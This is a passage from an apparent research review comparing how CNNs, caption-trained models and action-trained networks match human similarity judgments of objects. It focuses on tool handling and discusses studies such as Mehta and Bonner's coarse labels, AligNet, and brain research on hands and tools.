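The way a network was trained mattered more. Two versions of ResNet-152, a 152-layer CNN, learned from the same ImageNet labels. The version that labelled photographs more accurately (82.3 per cent against 79.3) did worse on the odd-one-out questions (50.7 per cent against 56.0). Changing only the loss of a ResNet-50, from squared error to one based on cosine similarity, raised its score from 49.9 to 56.7 per cent.

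All 16 designs are CNNs, so comparing them can't show whether convolution itself lowers scores. Two versions of a vision transformer trained on the same ImageNet labels scored 47.9 and 50.5 per cent, but their training settings differed from those of the CNNs.

Mahner and colleagues made a wider comparison of 162 models in 2026. They described each model's similarities among 22,248 photographs by 50 dimensions, then measured how well each dimension matched its closest counterpart in every other model and called the average match the dimension's "universality". Of the models trained to label the same ImageNet photographs, 34 were CNNs, 21 were transformers, six were MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention) and three were hybrids. Architecture had no significant effect on universality, but the confidence interval for the share of variation it explains extends up to 29 per cent.

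Models with more universal dimensions also tended to predict people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two measures. The training task had a clearer effect on universality than architecture did. Among 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same pictures for different tasks, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, ahead of those trained on three-dimensional structure.

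However, universality is a poor measure of how well a network represents handling. If most models lack a dimension for how people grip things, the few that have one will get a low universality score for it. A network that learned about three-dimensional structure could therefore represent grip better than other networks and still score lower on universality.

Cortinovis and colleagues did test one architectural change on action, the topographic layout, and it did not bring hands closer to tools.

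### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner left the architecture alone and changed the labels. Their method starts with a network that someone has already trained, such as CLIP, which turns each ImageNet photograph into a list of numbers. Photographs above the median on the first principal component of these numbers go into one class and the rest into another. Splitting at the median of the second component makes four classes, and the third makes eight:

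label = 4*b*₁ + 2*b*₂ + *b*₃

Here *b*₁ is 1 if the photograph is above the median on the first component and 0 otherwise, and *b*₂ and *b*₃ are defined the same way for the second and third components. A photograph above the median on the first and third components but not the second gets the label 5. Six components give 64 classes, the most that Mehta and Bonner used.

Some of the splits are easy to interpret, even though nobody chose what these classes should mean. CLIP's first component separates natural things from manufactured ones. Its second has photographs of big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

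Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random weights to predict the labels. The main one resembles AlexNet, with five convolutional layers. For comparison, they trained the same design on the same million photographs, with the same settings, to predict the original 1,000 labels. An eight-class label carries at most three bits of information about a photograph, compared with at most about ten for a 1,000-class label.

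The researchers tested each network by correlating its object dissimilarities with those from the 66-dimension model of the THINGS choices. They used 370 objects to select the best layer and the other 1,484 to score it.

The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network. It also scored higher than every pretrained network tested, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a large network that learned from images without labels. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether this lead was statistically significant, and the pretrained networks also differ from it in data and training. The comparison with the 1,000-class network is stronger evidence because only the labels changed.

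The eight-class network matched people better on 82 per cent of the 1,854 objects and in all ten broad groups of objects. The match improved most for living things and least for body parts and clothing. Networks trained on coarse CLIP-derived classes with only 10,000 photographs also matched people better than the 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

This may be because the loss treats hammers and hatchets differently in the two networks. They have different labels among the 1,000 but probably share one of the eight classes, so training on the eight can leave them together while separating both from animals and food. Training on coarse labels also does more than simplify the 1,000-class network's features. When Mehta and Bonner reduced those features to their main components, the reduced features still matched people's judgments less closely than a network trained on coarse labels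 did.

### Where the broad classes come from

CLIP learned from captions, so a network trained on CLIP's classes indirectly learns a little from them too. But the improvement doesn't require captions. Mehta and Bonner also derived classes from AlexNet, which had learned only from photographs and 1,000 labels, and every network trained on those classes matched people better than the 1,000-class network did. Classes from DINOv3 also worked, except when there were only two or four.

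The kind of class still matters. Networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels matched activity in higher visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. Classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, improved the match with people's judgments only when there were at least ten of them. Labels chosen with people in mind don't always help either. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 comparison, a ResNet-50 trained on EcoSet, another collection of labelled photographs, intended to produce networks that see more as people do, scored 50.6 per cent with a fitted readout, while one trained on ImageNet scored 56.1 per cent.

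In one experiment, Mehta and Bonner defined the classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, indoor or outdoor, and small enough to hold in a hand or larger. A language model assigned the ImageNet categories to the eight combinations, and the researchers corrected its answers. A network trained on these eight classes matched people's judgments better than the 1,000-class network but less well than the one trained on CLIP-derived classes.

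The size distinction is close to a label for graspability, but it leaves out how people handle an object. For example, it doesn't separate a hamster from a hammer, because both are small enough to hold. The network also learned all three distinctions together, so the result doesn't show how much size contributed.

Training on some of the handmade classes could even separate objects that people handle in similar ways. People pull both a paddle and a broom through a long stroke with two hands, but a paddle probably counts as outdoor and a broom as indoor, so training would make the network represent them as less similar.

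These results undermine the claim that CNNs as such are poor models of human similarity judgments. Changing only the training labels made a simple CNN match people's overall judgments better than much larger and newer networks did. Coarse labels also matched or improved on 1,000-class training in ResNet-50, the newer CNN ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, though Mehta and Bonner trained each of these networks only once per set of labels. The low scores of CNNs in earlier studies are therefore due more to the 1,000 labels than to convolution.

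Coarse labels still don't reward a CNN for grouping objects by how people move them. If a hammer, a hatchet and a screwdriver are all in one class, the training objective doesn't favor placing the hammer closer to the hatchet than to the screwdriver.

### Captions or more pictures?

Networks trained with captions tend to match human similarity judgments better than networks trained on ImageNet, at least with a fitted readout. But the caption-trained networks also learn from far more pictures, and more varied ones.

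The table shows odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS with a fitted readout. The last network comes from the 2025 AligNet study, which used a larger set of human choices and a different test set, so small differences between its accuracy and that of the others mean little.

| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million, with labels | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million, with labels | 56.1% |
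| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 400 million, with captions | 59.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 400 million, with captions | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | about 3 billion, with labels | 61.2% |
| SigLIP-So400m | a large web collection, with captions | 61.7% |

The noise ceiling for these choices is about 67 per cent. A model fitted only to people's choices reaches about 64 per cent, but it can't predict anything about objects outside the set.

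The two ResNet-50s have similar designs, and the one trained with captions scored almost four points higher, but it was also trained on about 300 times as many pictures. ViT-G/14 was trained with about 30,000 category labels and no captions, and it did as well as the networks trained with captions, so captions are not necessary for this level of accuracy. More data of the same kind may not add much. The image-and-text models in Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 study all scored between about 60 and 61.5 per cent, although the largest was trained on 6.6 billion images and the smallest on 400 million.

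The ranking can reverse without a readout. With its features as trained, CLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 46.7 per cent, below AlexNet's 50.5.

Mahner and colleagues' 2026 study made a better-controlled comparison of nine vision transformers, all trained on the same 15 million photographs. Some learned by matching pictures with captions, some by SimCLR, which uses no captions, and some by a combination of the two. The networks trained only to match captions had the lowest universality, but the differences were not significant. With only nine networks, the test could have missed a fairly large effect. It also didn't directly compare the networks' alignment with people.

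### Asking a model, or reading its captions

Newer vision-language models can take two pictures as input and answer a question about them. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several of these models rate the visual similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs from 1 to 9. Averaged over kinds of rock, their ratings correlated most strongly with people's. The image encoders of CLIP-type models came next, followed by networks trained only to label pictures.

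The gap was especially large for hue. After the researchers rotated each model's similarities to line up with the human dimensions, the correlation for red against green was 0.75 for the best vision-language model, 0.09 for a CLIP-type encoder and 0.01 for ResNet-50.

Language training is only one possible reason for the vision-language models' advantage. The researchers asked these models about visual similarity, but for the other networks they calculated distances that weighted every feature equally. The models also differed in size and training data. Knowledge of handling doesn't explain the advantage, because the rocks differed in properties such as colour, grain and shine, and nobody was asked how to use them.

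Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, tested how well words alone could model people's similarity judgments. Eight people had arranged 100 photographs of everyday scenes by similarity. Five vision-language models wrote a caption for each photograph, and language models trained only on text converted the captions into lists of numbers. The researchers compared the similarities between these lists with people's arrangements.

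The best captions matched people's similarity judgments better than any of the six vision networks in the study, including two that had learned from captions. One combination came close to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. Language models built to represent the meaning of whole passages did better than those trained to predict the next word.

A short description can therefore contain much of what people use to compare scenes. But the models generated the captions from the photographs and had already selected which details to mention. The result doesn't show that training a vision network with captions makes its features more human-like.

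Language might help with similarities in how people handle objects. Without seeing either tool, a text model can learn that people swing both hammers and hatchets, and a caption that names the objects lets it use that knowledge. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the words in the captions were verbs. Removing them and repeating the comparison would show whether descriptions of action contribute to the match.

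Walbrin and colleagues found that CLIP's features predict grip on unfamiliar objects, but they did not test a matched network without captions on those objects. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to train the same CNN twice on the same photographs, once with captions and once without, and compare the two versions on objects that look different but that people handle alike.

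### Training on people's judgments

Readouts that combine features can predict people's judgments better than Peterson and colleagues' reweighting. In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) used VGG-16 to predict which of two bird photographs people would find more like a third. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The original features predicted 67.8 per cent of the choices, Peterson and colleagues' method 78.0 per cent, and the most flexible transformation 90.3 per cent. Accuracy was lower for photographs left out of the fit.

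These methods leave the network itself unchanged. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses human judgments to retrain it. Collecting new judgments from people is expensive, so a "teacher" network learns from the THINGS choices and then produces judgments for other pictures:

1. A statistical model estimates how likely people are to pick each of the three pairs in a THINGS triplet as the most similar. This records how divided people are as well as which answer is most common.
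2. The researchers fit a linear transformation, plus a constant, to the features of SigLIP so that its similarities reproduce those probabilities. The transformed network is the teacher.
3. The teacher's features sort the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. A program draws about ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. The teacher assigns a probability to each of the three pairs in every triplet.
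5. Other networks, the "students", train to give the same probabilities. A penalty keeps their weights close to the original values.

For one triplet, the student's loss is

loss = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a pair, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives the pairs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.18, and one that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.03. The loss is zero only when all three agree, so the student learns how close a decision is as well as which pair wins.

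The transformation raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, against a noise ceiling of 66.7. All the student models improved on THINGS too, by 21 to 74 per cent of their original scores.

The team then collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Some triplets show three very different kinds of thing, others show three examples of one category, and the rest show two examples of one category and one of another.

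| Triplets | Agreement between people | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| One category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two categories | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Some of the network scores are higher than the human ceiling, which is how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. Networks are scored against the majority's answer, so a network that always gives the typical answer can score higher than the average person.

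The largest improvement was on triplets from three different categories. Before AligNet training, the best student on these was DINOv2, which had learned without labels or captions, so a relatively good score here didn't require captions either. The students' uncertainty also became more human, and its correlation with people's response times on the same triplets rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

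Training moved the networks' representations of pictures from the same broad category closer together and those of pictures from different broad categories further apart. In one student network, for example, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after training they were closer to other animals.

All the students were vision transformers, so the study doesn't show how well the procedure works for CNNs.

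### How a broad gain can hide errors on handling

The 82 per cent figure from Mehta and Bonner shows how little an overall score can reveal about handling. For each object, they ranked the other 1,853 by similarity and correlated the network's ranking with people's. Suppose people consider a baseball bat the closest object to a tennis racket. A network agrees with people about the order of everything else but puts the bat in 100th place. The bat is then 99 places too low, and 99 other objects are each one place too high. The squared differences add up to 99² + 99 = 9,900, and Spearman's correlation is

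1 − 6 × 9,900 / (1,853 × (1,853² − 1)) ≈ 0.99999

The network would score almost perfectly on the racket even though it missed the racket's closest match. Mixing up tools with animals would lower the score far more, because it would move hundreds of objects at once. A network can therefore improve on most objects, including tools, just by separating the broad groups better.

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by what makes two objects alike, using 45 dimensions that a statistical model had found in people's choices. They kept the triplets that this model predicted correctly and assigned each to the dimension on which the chosen pair scored highest. Networks generally did well on food and animals. On sports-related objects, the image-and-text models and ViT-G/14 did much better than the networks trained on ImageNet.

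Of the dimensions discussed, sport is probably the closest to handling, since people swing rackets, bats and clubs. But sports equipment also includes helmets and nets, which people don't swing. A network could learn to group all of these objects from pictures of players and pitches, without representing any movement.

AligNet is also limited because the researchers fitted the teacher's transformation to judgments of randomly chosen THINGS triplets, few of which depend on how people handle the objects. If the teacher represents a screwdriver as more similar to an awl than to a corkscrew, the students will learn to do the same.

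AligNet's training could make some errors worse because it tends to move broad categories, such as food and tools, apart. This would help on most triplets with a food and two tools, but it would hurt on the few in which people group the food with a tool because of how they hold them. For example, people dip a French fry in ketchup much as they dip a brush in paint.

Researchers could check this with the existing THINGS choices. They would need separate ratings of appearance, category and handling to find the triplets in which handling favours a different pair than appearance and category do. They could then compare each network's accuracy on those triplets before and after the change in training. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released the AligNet models, so testing those networks would require no new training.

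## Learning from action

Training on pictures and captions gives a network no feedback about what happens when a hand closes on an object. Some researchers therefore propose that networks should learn from action, but this can mean at least four things:

- action labels, which name what a person could do with an object or in a place;
- video of people using things;
- grasp prediction, in which a network learns where and how a hand or gripper should close on an object;
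- an agent, such as a robot, that acts on objects and learns from the results.

Only the last requires a body, real or simulated. The other three can use pictures and measurements that someone else has collected.

### What action labels reward

Object labels give a network no reason to represent a hammer and a hatchet as similar, but action labels can. Suppose a network has to predict which movements an object requires. Let *a*ₖ be 1 if movement *k* applies and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q*ₖ be the probability that the network gives that movement. A common loss for this kind of task is

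loss = −Σₖ [*a*ₖ ln *q*ₖ + (1 − *a*ₖ) ln(1 − *q*ₖ)]

If "swing" and "twist" are the only movements, the hammer and the hatchet are both labelled (1, 0) and a screwdriver is labelled (0, 1). A network that gives the hatchet probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.21. If it treats the hatchet like a screwdriver and gives 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 4.61. The network can therefore use the same features for hammers and hatchets. The 54 postures and movements that Caglar and colleagues used to describe handling would make suitable labels.

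A network could also learn these answers by recognising each kind of tool and memorising its movements. That might be enough to group familiar tools as people do, but it wouldn't help with a tool the network had never seen.

### Six ways of moving through a scene

The closest experiment with action labels concerns places, not handheld objects. Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues studied whether people and networks represent scenes by how a person could move through them (walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing). *Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) used 231 colour photographs, divided equally among indoor, natural outdoor and manmade outdoor scenes. None had prominent objects, people or animals. In an online experiment, 152 people marked the scenes' possible actions, objects, materials, category and general properties, with about 22 people judging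 each scene for each property.

Each scene's action ratings form a list of six proportions, and the team calculated the dissimilarity between two scenes as one minus the correlation between their lists. In an invented example, with the actions in the order above, a lake might score (0.1, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8, 0) and a footpath (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0, 0). Their correlation is −0.49, so their dissimilarity is 1.49. An indoor swimming pool would be much closer to the lake, even though the two differ in walls, materials and lighting.

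Dissimilarities based on action correlated at only 0.30 on average with those based on the other properties, which correlated at 0.61 with one another. Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues (2024) also report in *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* that the other visual properties together explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in the action ratings.

The team also scanned people's brains as they looked at 90 of the scenes, starting with 12 people and reaching 20 by 2024. Among the first 12, the action ratings matched activity in all three scene-selective brain areas better than any other property did. The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), reports that scene-selective cortex represents possible actions independently of the other properties, whatever task people are doing. A follow-up that recorded electrical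 activity from the scalp, *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), found signs of these representations within 200 milliseconds.

In the 2025 study, Bartnik and Groen found that three CNNs trained to label places (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) matched the action ratings much less closely than the other ratings, even at each network's best layer. Networks trained for a range of other visual tasks also matched the action ratings less closely than the object ratings. Training networks directly on action labels improved the match with people, as did using numerical representations of language about possible actions, but no model fully captured people's judgments. The study's preprint, *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, reports the best match for a large multimodal model that combined visual features with language.

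In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen explains the gap by saying that people connect perception to physical experience, while AI models "only exist in a computer". The experiments didn't test this explanation, because they didn't vary physical experience. The two changes that helped, action labels and language, don't involve a body. People can also tell that a lake is suitable for a boat without having sailed one.

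The networks may also have failed to use information that the scenes contain. In *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception*, people drew the paths they would take through various scenes, and different people drew similar paths. Networks' features correlated only weakly with these paths and much more strongly with the objects in the scenes.

These results are encouraging for action labels, but they may not apply to tools. The six actions are broad and depend on large, visible surfaces such as water, roads and slopes. How people handle a tool can depend on a small difference at its tip, and a single label such as "use" can cover many different movements.

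### Why action videos may not teach handling

Training on video, which shows tools in use, did not bring the representations of hands and tools closer together in Cortinovis and colleagues' network. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* suggests two reasons. One is that labels such as "opening" are too abstract. People open a jar by twisting the lid and a drawer by pulling it, but a network can learn to give both videos the same label without distinguishing the movements. The other is that the network treats the frames as static patterns and is not sensitive to how the action unfolds, so it misses movements that a single frame doesn't show, such as the twist of a screwdriver.

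Networks can also ignore the person altogether. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) trained ResNet-50s to recognise 121 actions from video frames, then tested them on the original videos, on versions with only the person against black, and on versions with the person removed and the gap filled in. The networks and 28 people chose from five possible answers, so chance accuracy was 20 per cent.

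| | Original | Person only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 93.9% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary network | 52.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary network with motion | 57.5% | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Two-stream network | 66.3% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Two-stream network with motion | 75.0% | 73.8% | 38.8% |

The ordinary network did no better than chance when its input showed only the person. The test used the 50 actions that this network had classified best, so difficult actions can't explain the result.

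The two-stream network has one ResNet-50 for the person and another for the background. Its loss is the sum of three cross-entropy losses:

loss = loss(person) + loss + loss(both)

In ordinary training, a network that can recognise an action from the background gains little from also using the person. Here the first term stays high until the network can recognise actions from the person alone.

The networks "with motion" also received an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. On the person-only videos, this estimate raised the ordinary network's score by 2.5 percentage points and the two-stream network's by 11.3. Motion information may therefore help little unless training also makes the network attend to the person.

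This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separate streams, because only the two-stream network had seen people against a black background during training. Aglinskas and Anzellotti tested how well the networks classify actions, but not what the networks learned about the objects in people's hands. A similar method for tools could use separate losses for the hand, the tool and the background.

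### Grasps, first-person video and robots

Predicting grasps gives a network more precise information than a word such as "opening". *Generative Grasp Detection and Estimation with Concept Learning-based Safety Criteria* (2025) examines a CNN that predicts the quality, angle and width of a grasp at every pixel. In an initial inspection, some features responded to pliers, scissors and a wrench, which have similar symmetries. Grasp training may therefore lead a network to group different tools, though shape could explain this group.

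Even perfect grasp prediction would capture only part of how people handle objects. A gripper could close on a screwdriver and an awl at the same angle and width, even though people use the two tools differently.

Models with no body or grasp training can often name a suitable grasp. *Using Visual Language Models to Control Bionic Hands* (2025) tested eight models that answer questions about pictures. All recognised more than 97 per cent of the objects' shapes, but their accuracy at choosing a type of grasp ranged from 44.1 to 91.2 per cent. Some errors were reasonable, such as choosing a palm grasp for a marker, which works but is less efficient. The wide range suggests that recognising an object's general shape isn't enough to know how to hold it.

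First-person video can add information about the wearer's movements. In *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects*, Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2024) used four video datasets in which people turn or move objects. Their loss matches each action to the features of the images before and after it. This improved the network's recognition of object categories, apparently because its representations of different objects of the same kind became better aligned across viewpoints. That could reduce the viewpoint sensitivity that German and Jacobs found in VGG-16, but turning an object to look at it is different from using it, as when someone swings a hammer.

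*What Can You Learn from Your Muscles?* (2020) found that adding people's body movements and gaze to training produced more informative visual features than vision alone. *Unique Lives, Shared World* (2025) trained separate models on video from different people's lives and compared the models.

Pushing and grasping can reveal properties that a photograph may not show, such as whether an object slides or tips over. In *The Curious Robot*, Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016) had a robot push, poke, grasp and look at objects on a table. They trained a single CNN on more than 130,000 of these interactions, then tested it on classifying images and retrieving similar ones.

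Many newer robot systems start from a model already trained on pictures and text, then learn to predict a robot's movements. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) notes that these systems mostly represent actions by their positions in physical space, not by how language groups them. This is nearly the opposite of the problem with "opening". A short tap and a long swing of a hammer follow different paths, but people may regard both as hammering. Robot training can also damage what a model learned from pictures and text, and *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) describes preserving it as a central challenge. A robot model could therefore improve on handling while its overall match with people gets worse.

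*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compared the representations of an agent trained to carry out written commands to those of language models and models trained on pictures and text, and found them partly similar. This suggests that learning to act and learning from words can lead to some of the same distinctions, but it doesn't show that the agent's distinctions are more human.

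None of these studies compared a network's features for handheld objects with people's similarity judgments. The closest comparisons used other material. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) trained video models on people's similarity judgments of social videos. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) trained networks to predict what the eyes will see next as they move around a scene. These networks matched activity in people's visual cortex at least as well as other leading models. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) compared models with brain activity during Atari games.

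### Usable parts in networks trained without action

Models can learn something about how objects are used without any action training. In *What Does CLIP Know About Peeling a Banana?*, Cuttano, Rosi and colleagues (2024) built AffordanceCLIP, which marks the part of an object that a person would use for a given action. It adds a small number of trainable weights to CLIP and needs no examples that pair actions with objects. It accepts any action as a prompt and performs competitively with systems trained specifically for the task.

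CLIP's caption-trained features therefore already contain information about where usable parts are. But a model can locate a hammer's handle without representing the hammer as similar to a hatchet. Similarity studies usually compare one list of features for each whole picture, and information about the handle may have little effect on that list.

*Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. The features in CLIP's middle layers reflect an object's geometry, but those in deeper layers reflect its category instead. The DINO networks, which learned from images alone, represent parts more stably. Networks that represented geometry better were also better at recognising what parts are for. A comparison using CLIP's final features could therefore miss information in its middle layers about how an object is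 handled.

### Do people need hands to learn about tools?

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that animals learn how the world works by acting on it, and that human language builds on this knowledge. Most AI systems for robots instead start with language and learn mainly from data that someone else selected. If they are right, recordings of other people's movements would not be enough.

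Studies of people born without hands challenge the strongest form of this argument. Harvard University (2017) describes a study by Ella Striem-Amit, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza of a visual area that responds to both hands and tools and is well connected to brain regions involved in using tools. People born without hands showed the typical pattern, which suggests that the area can respond to both without practice with one's own hands.

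The visual system can group hands with tools without any experience of using hands. Motor learning may still play a part, since many people born without arms use tools with their feet, for example to eat with a fork (*Tool Use and Generalized Motor Programs*). They have also seen other people use their hands. In Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017), Striem-Amit suggests that the pattern may need no experience at all, but says that the team has not studied relatives who have watched someone use tools with their feet but have not done so themselves.

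Vision isn't essential for a response to tools either. Peelen, Bracci and colleagues (2013), in *Tool selectivity in left occipitotemporal cortex develops without vision*, scanned 14 people blind from birth and 16 sighted people as they listened to the names of tools, animals and objects too large to handle, and found the tool-selective area in both groups. But blind people can handle tools and hear about them, and people without hands can see tools and use them with their feet. Visual or motor experience alone may be enough, or the brain may be predisposed to organise itself this way.

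Motor experience seems to matter more outside the visual system. In *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation*, people born with one hand had a weaker representation of the missing hand in sensorimotor cortex than people with two hands. Even there, some knowledge of action may not depend on a particular body part. Teber's *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* describes a later study by Striem-Amit's group, which reports that the brain's organisation by type of action extends to tool use, even in people born without hands.

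None of this shows that a network could learn the same organisation from video. If people are born with a predisposition to group hands with tools, a network without that predisposition might need more information than people do.

### Grasping a knife by the handle or the blade

Most brain studies of tools use pictures, but in *Hand-selective visual regions represent how to grasp 3D tools*, Knights, Mansfield and colleagues had people grasp real objects in the scanner. The tools were a 3D-printed knife, spoon and pizza cutter with identical handles. A recorded voice told people to grasp the left or right side, so they grasped either the handle, as for normal use, or the working end. To control for the direction of the movement, people also grasped plain bars matched to the tools in length, width and depth. The objects were visible only in quarter-second flashes, so people didn't see their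 hands moving.

In 19 people, activity in hand-selective areas of visual and parietal cortex differed depending on whether they grasped a tool by its handle or its working end. This difference did not appear when they grasped bars instead of tools, so the direction of the reach can't explain it. It also didn't appear in areas selective for tools, objects or bodies, even where these partly overlapped with the hand areas.

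An area that responds to pictures of tools may therefore carry little information about how to grasp them. A network could predict that area's activity without representing grasping, so the hand-selective areas would be a better test.

The result shows that areas selective for pictures of hands carry information about real grasps, but it doesn't show how they acquired it. People could have learned to associate tools with their handles by watching others, using the tools themselves, or both. Repeating the experiment with people who use tools only with their feet would help distinguish these possibilities.

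### An experiment that would decide

The clearest test would train copies of the same CNN on the same pictures, with and without information about action. The pictures could be video frames of people using several hundred kinds of object. Three versions would start with the same weights and see the frames in the same order:

- Version A learns only the object labels.
- Version B also learns to predict the hand's grip and movement over the next second.
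- Version C has the same extra task as B, but with the movements swapped between kinds of object, so that a hammer might always have the movements of a corkscrew.

Version C is needed because an extra task could improve a network's features even if the movement information were wrong. Researchers would repeat the training from several random starting points.

The test would use still pictures of single objects on a plain background, without hands, and only of kinds that did not appear in training. One group of people would choose the odd one out from each triplet with no mention of action, while separate groups would rate the objects' visual similarity and how people handle them. The main test would use triplets in which all three objects match in overall shape, but the pair most alike in handling is not the pair most alike in detailed appearance. The noise ceiling for these triplets would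 show how consistently people choose by handling.

| Result on new objects | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| B beats A and C without fitting | action training makes handling count more in the network's similarities |
| B beats A and C only with a fitted readout | the network learns about handling but gives it little weight |
| B and C beat A by the same amount | the extra task helps, but correct information about movement doesn't |
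| B does no better than A | this action training doesn't help with new objects |

The test would need many triplets, because when accuracy is near 50 per cent, its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent triplets but about 8 points with 40. Cortinovis and colleagues' 72 pictures could also be used to test quickly whether version B represents hands as more similar to tools than to other graspable objects, although training would have to exclude the tools in those pictures.

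A second experiment could test whether a network needs to act for itself. A simulated agent would pick up and use objects, learning from its successes and failures, while a comparable network saw the same pictures without the actions or results. If the agent's network matched human similarity judgments better, information about action would be useful. But a third network that received a complete recording of the pictures, actions and results, and made the same updates, would end up with the same weights as the agent's, so having a body matters for such a network only because of the data it provides. To test whether choosing its own actions gives the agent better data, researchers could compare it with a network trained on an equal amount of data from actions that someone else chose.
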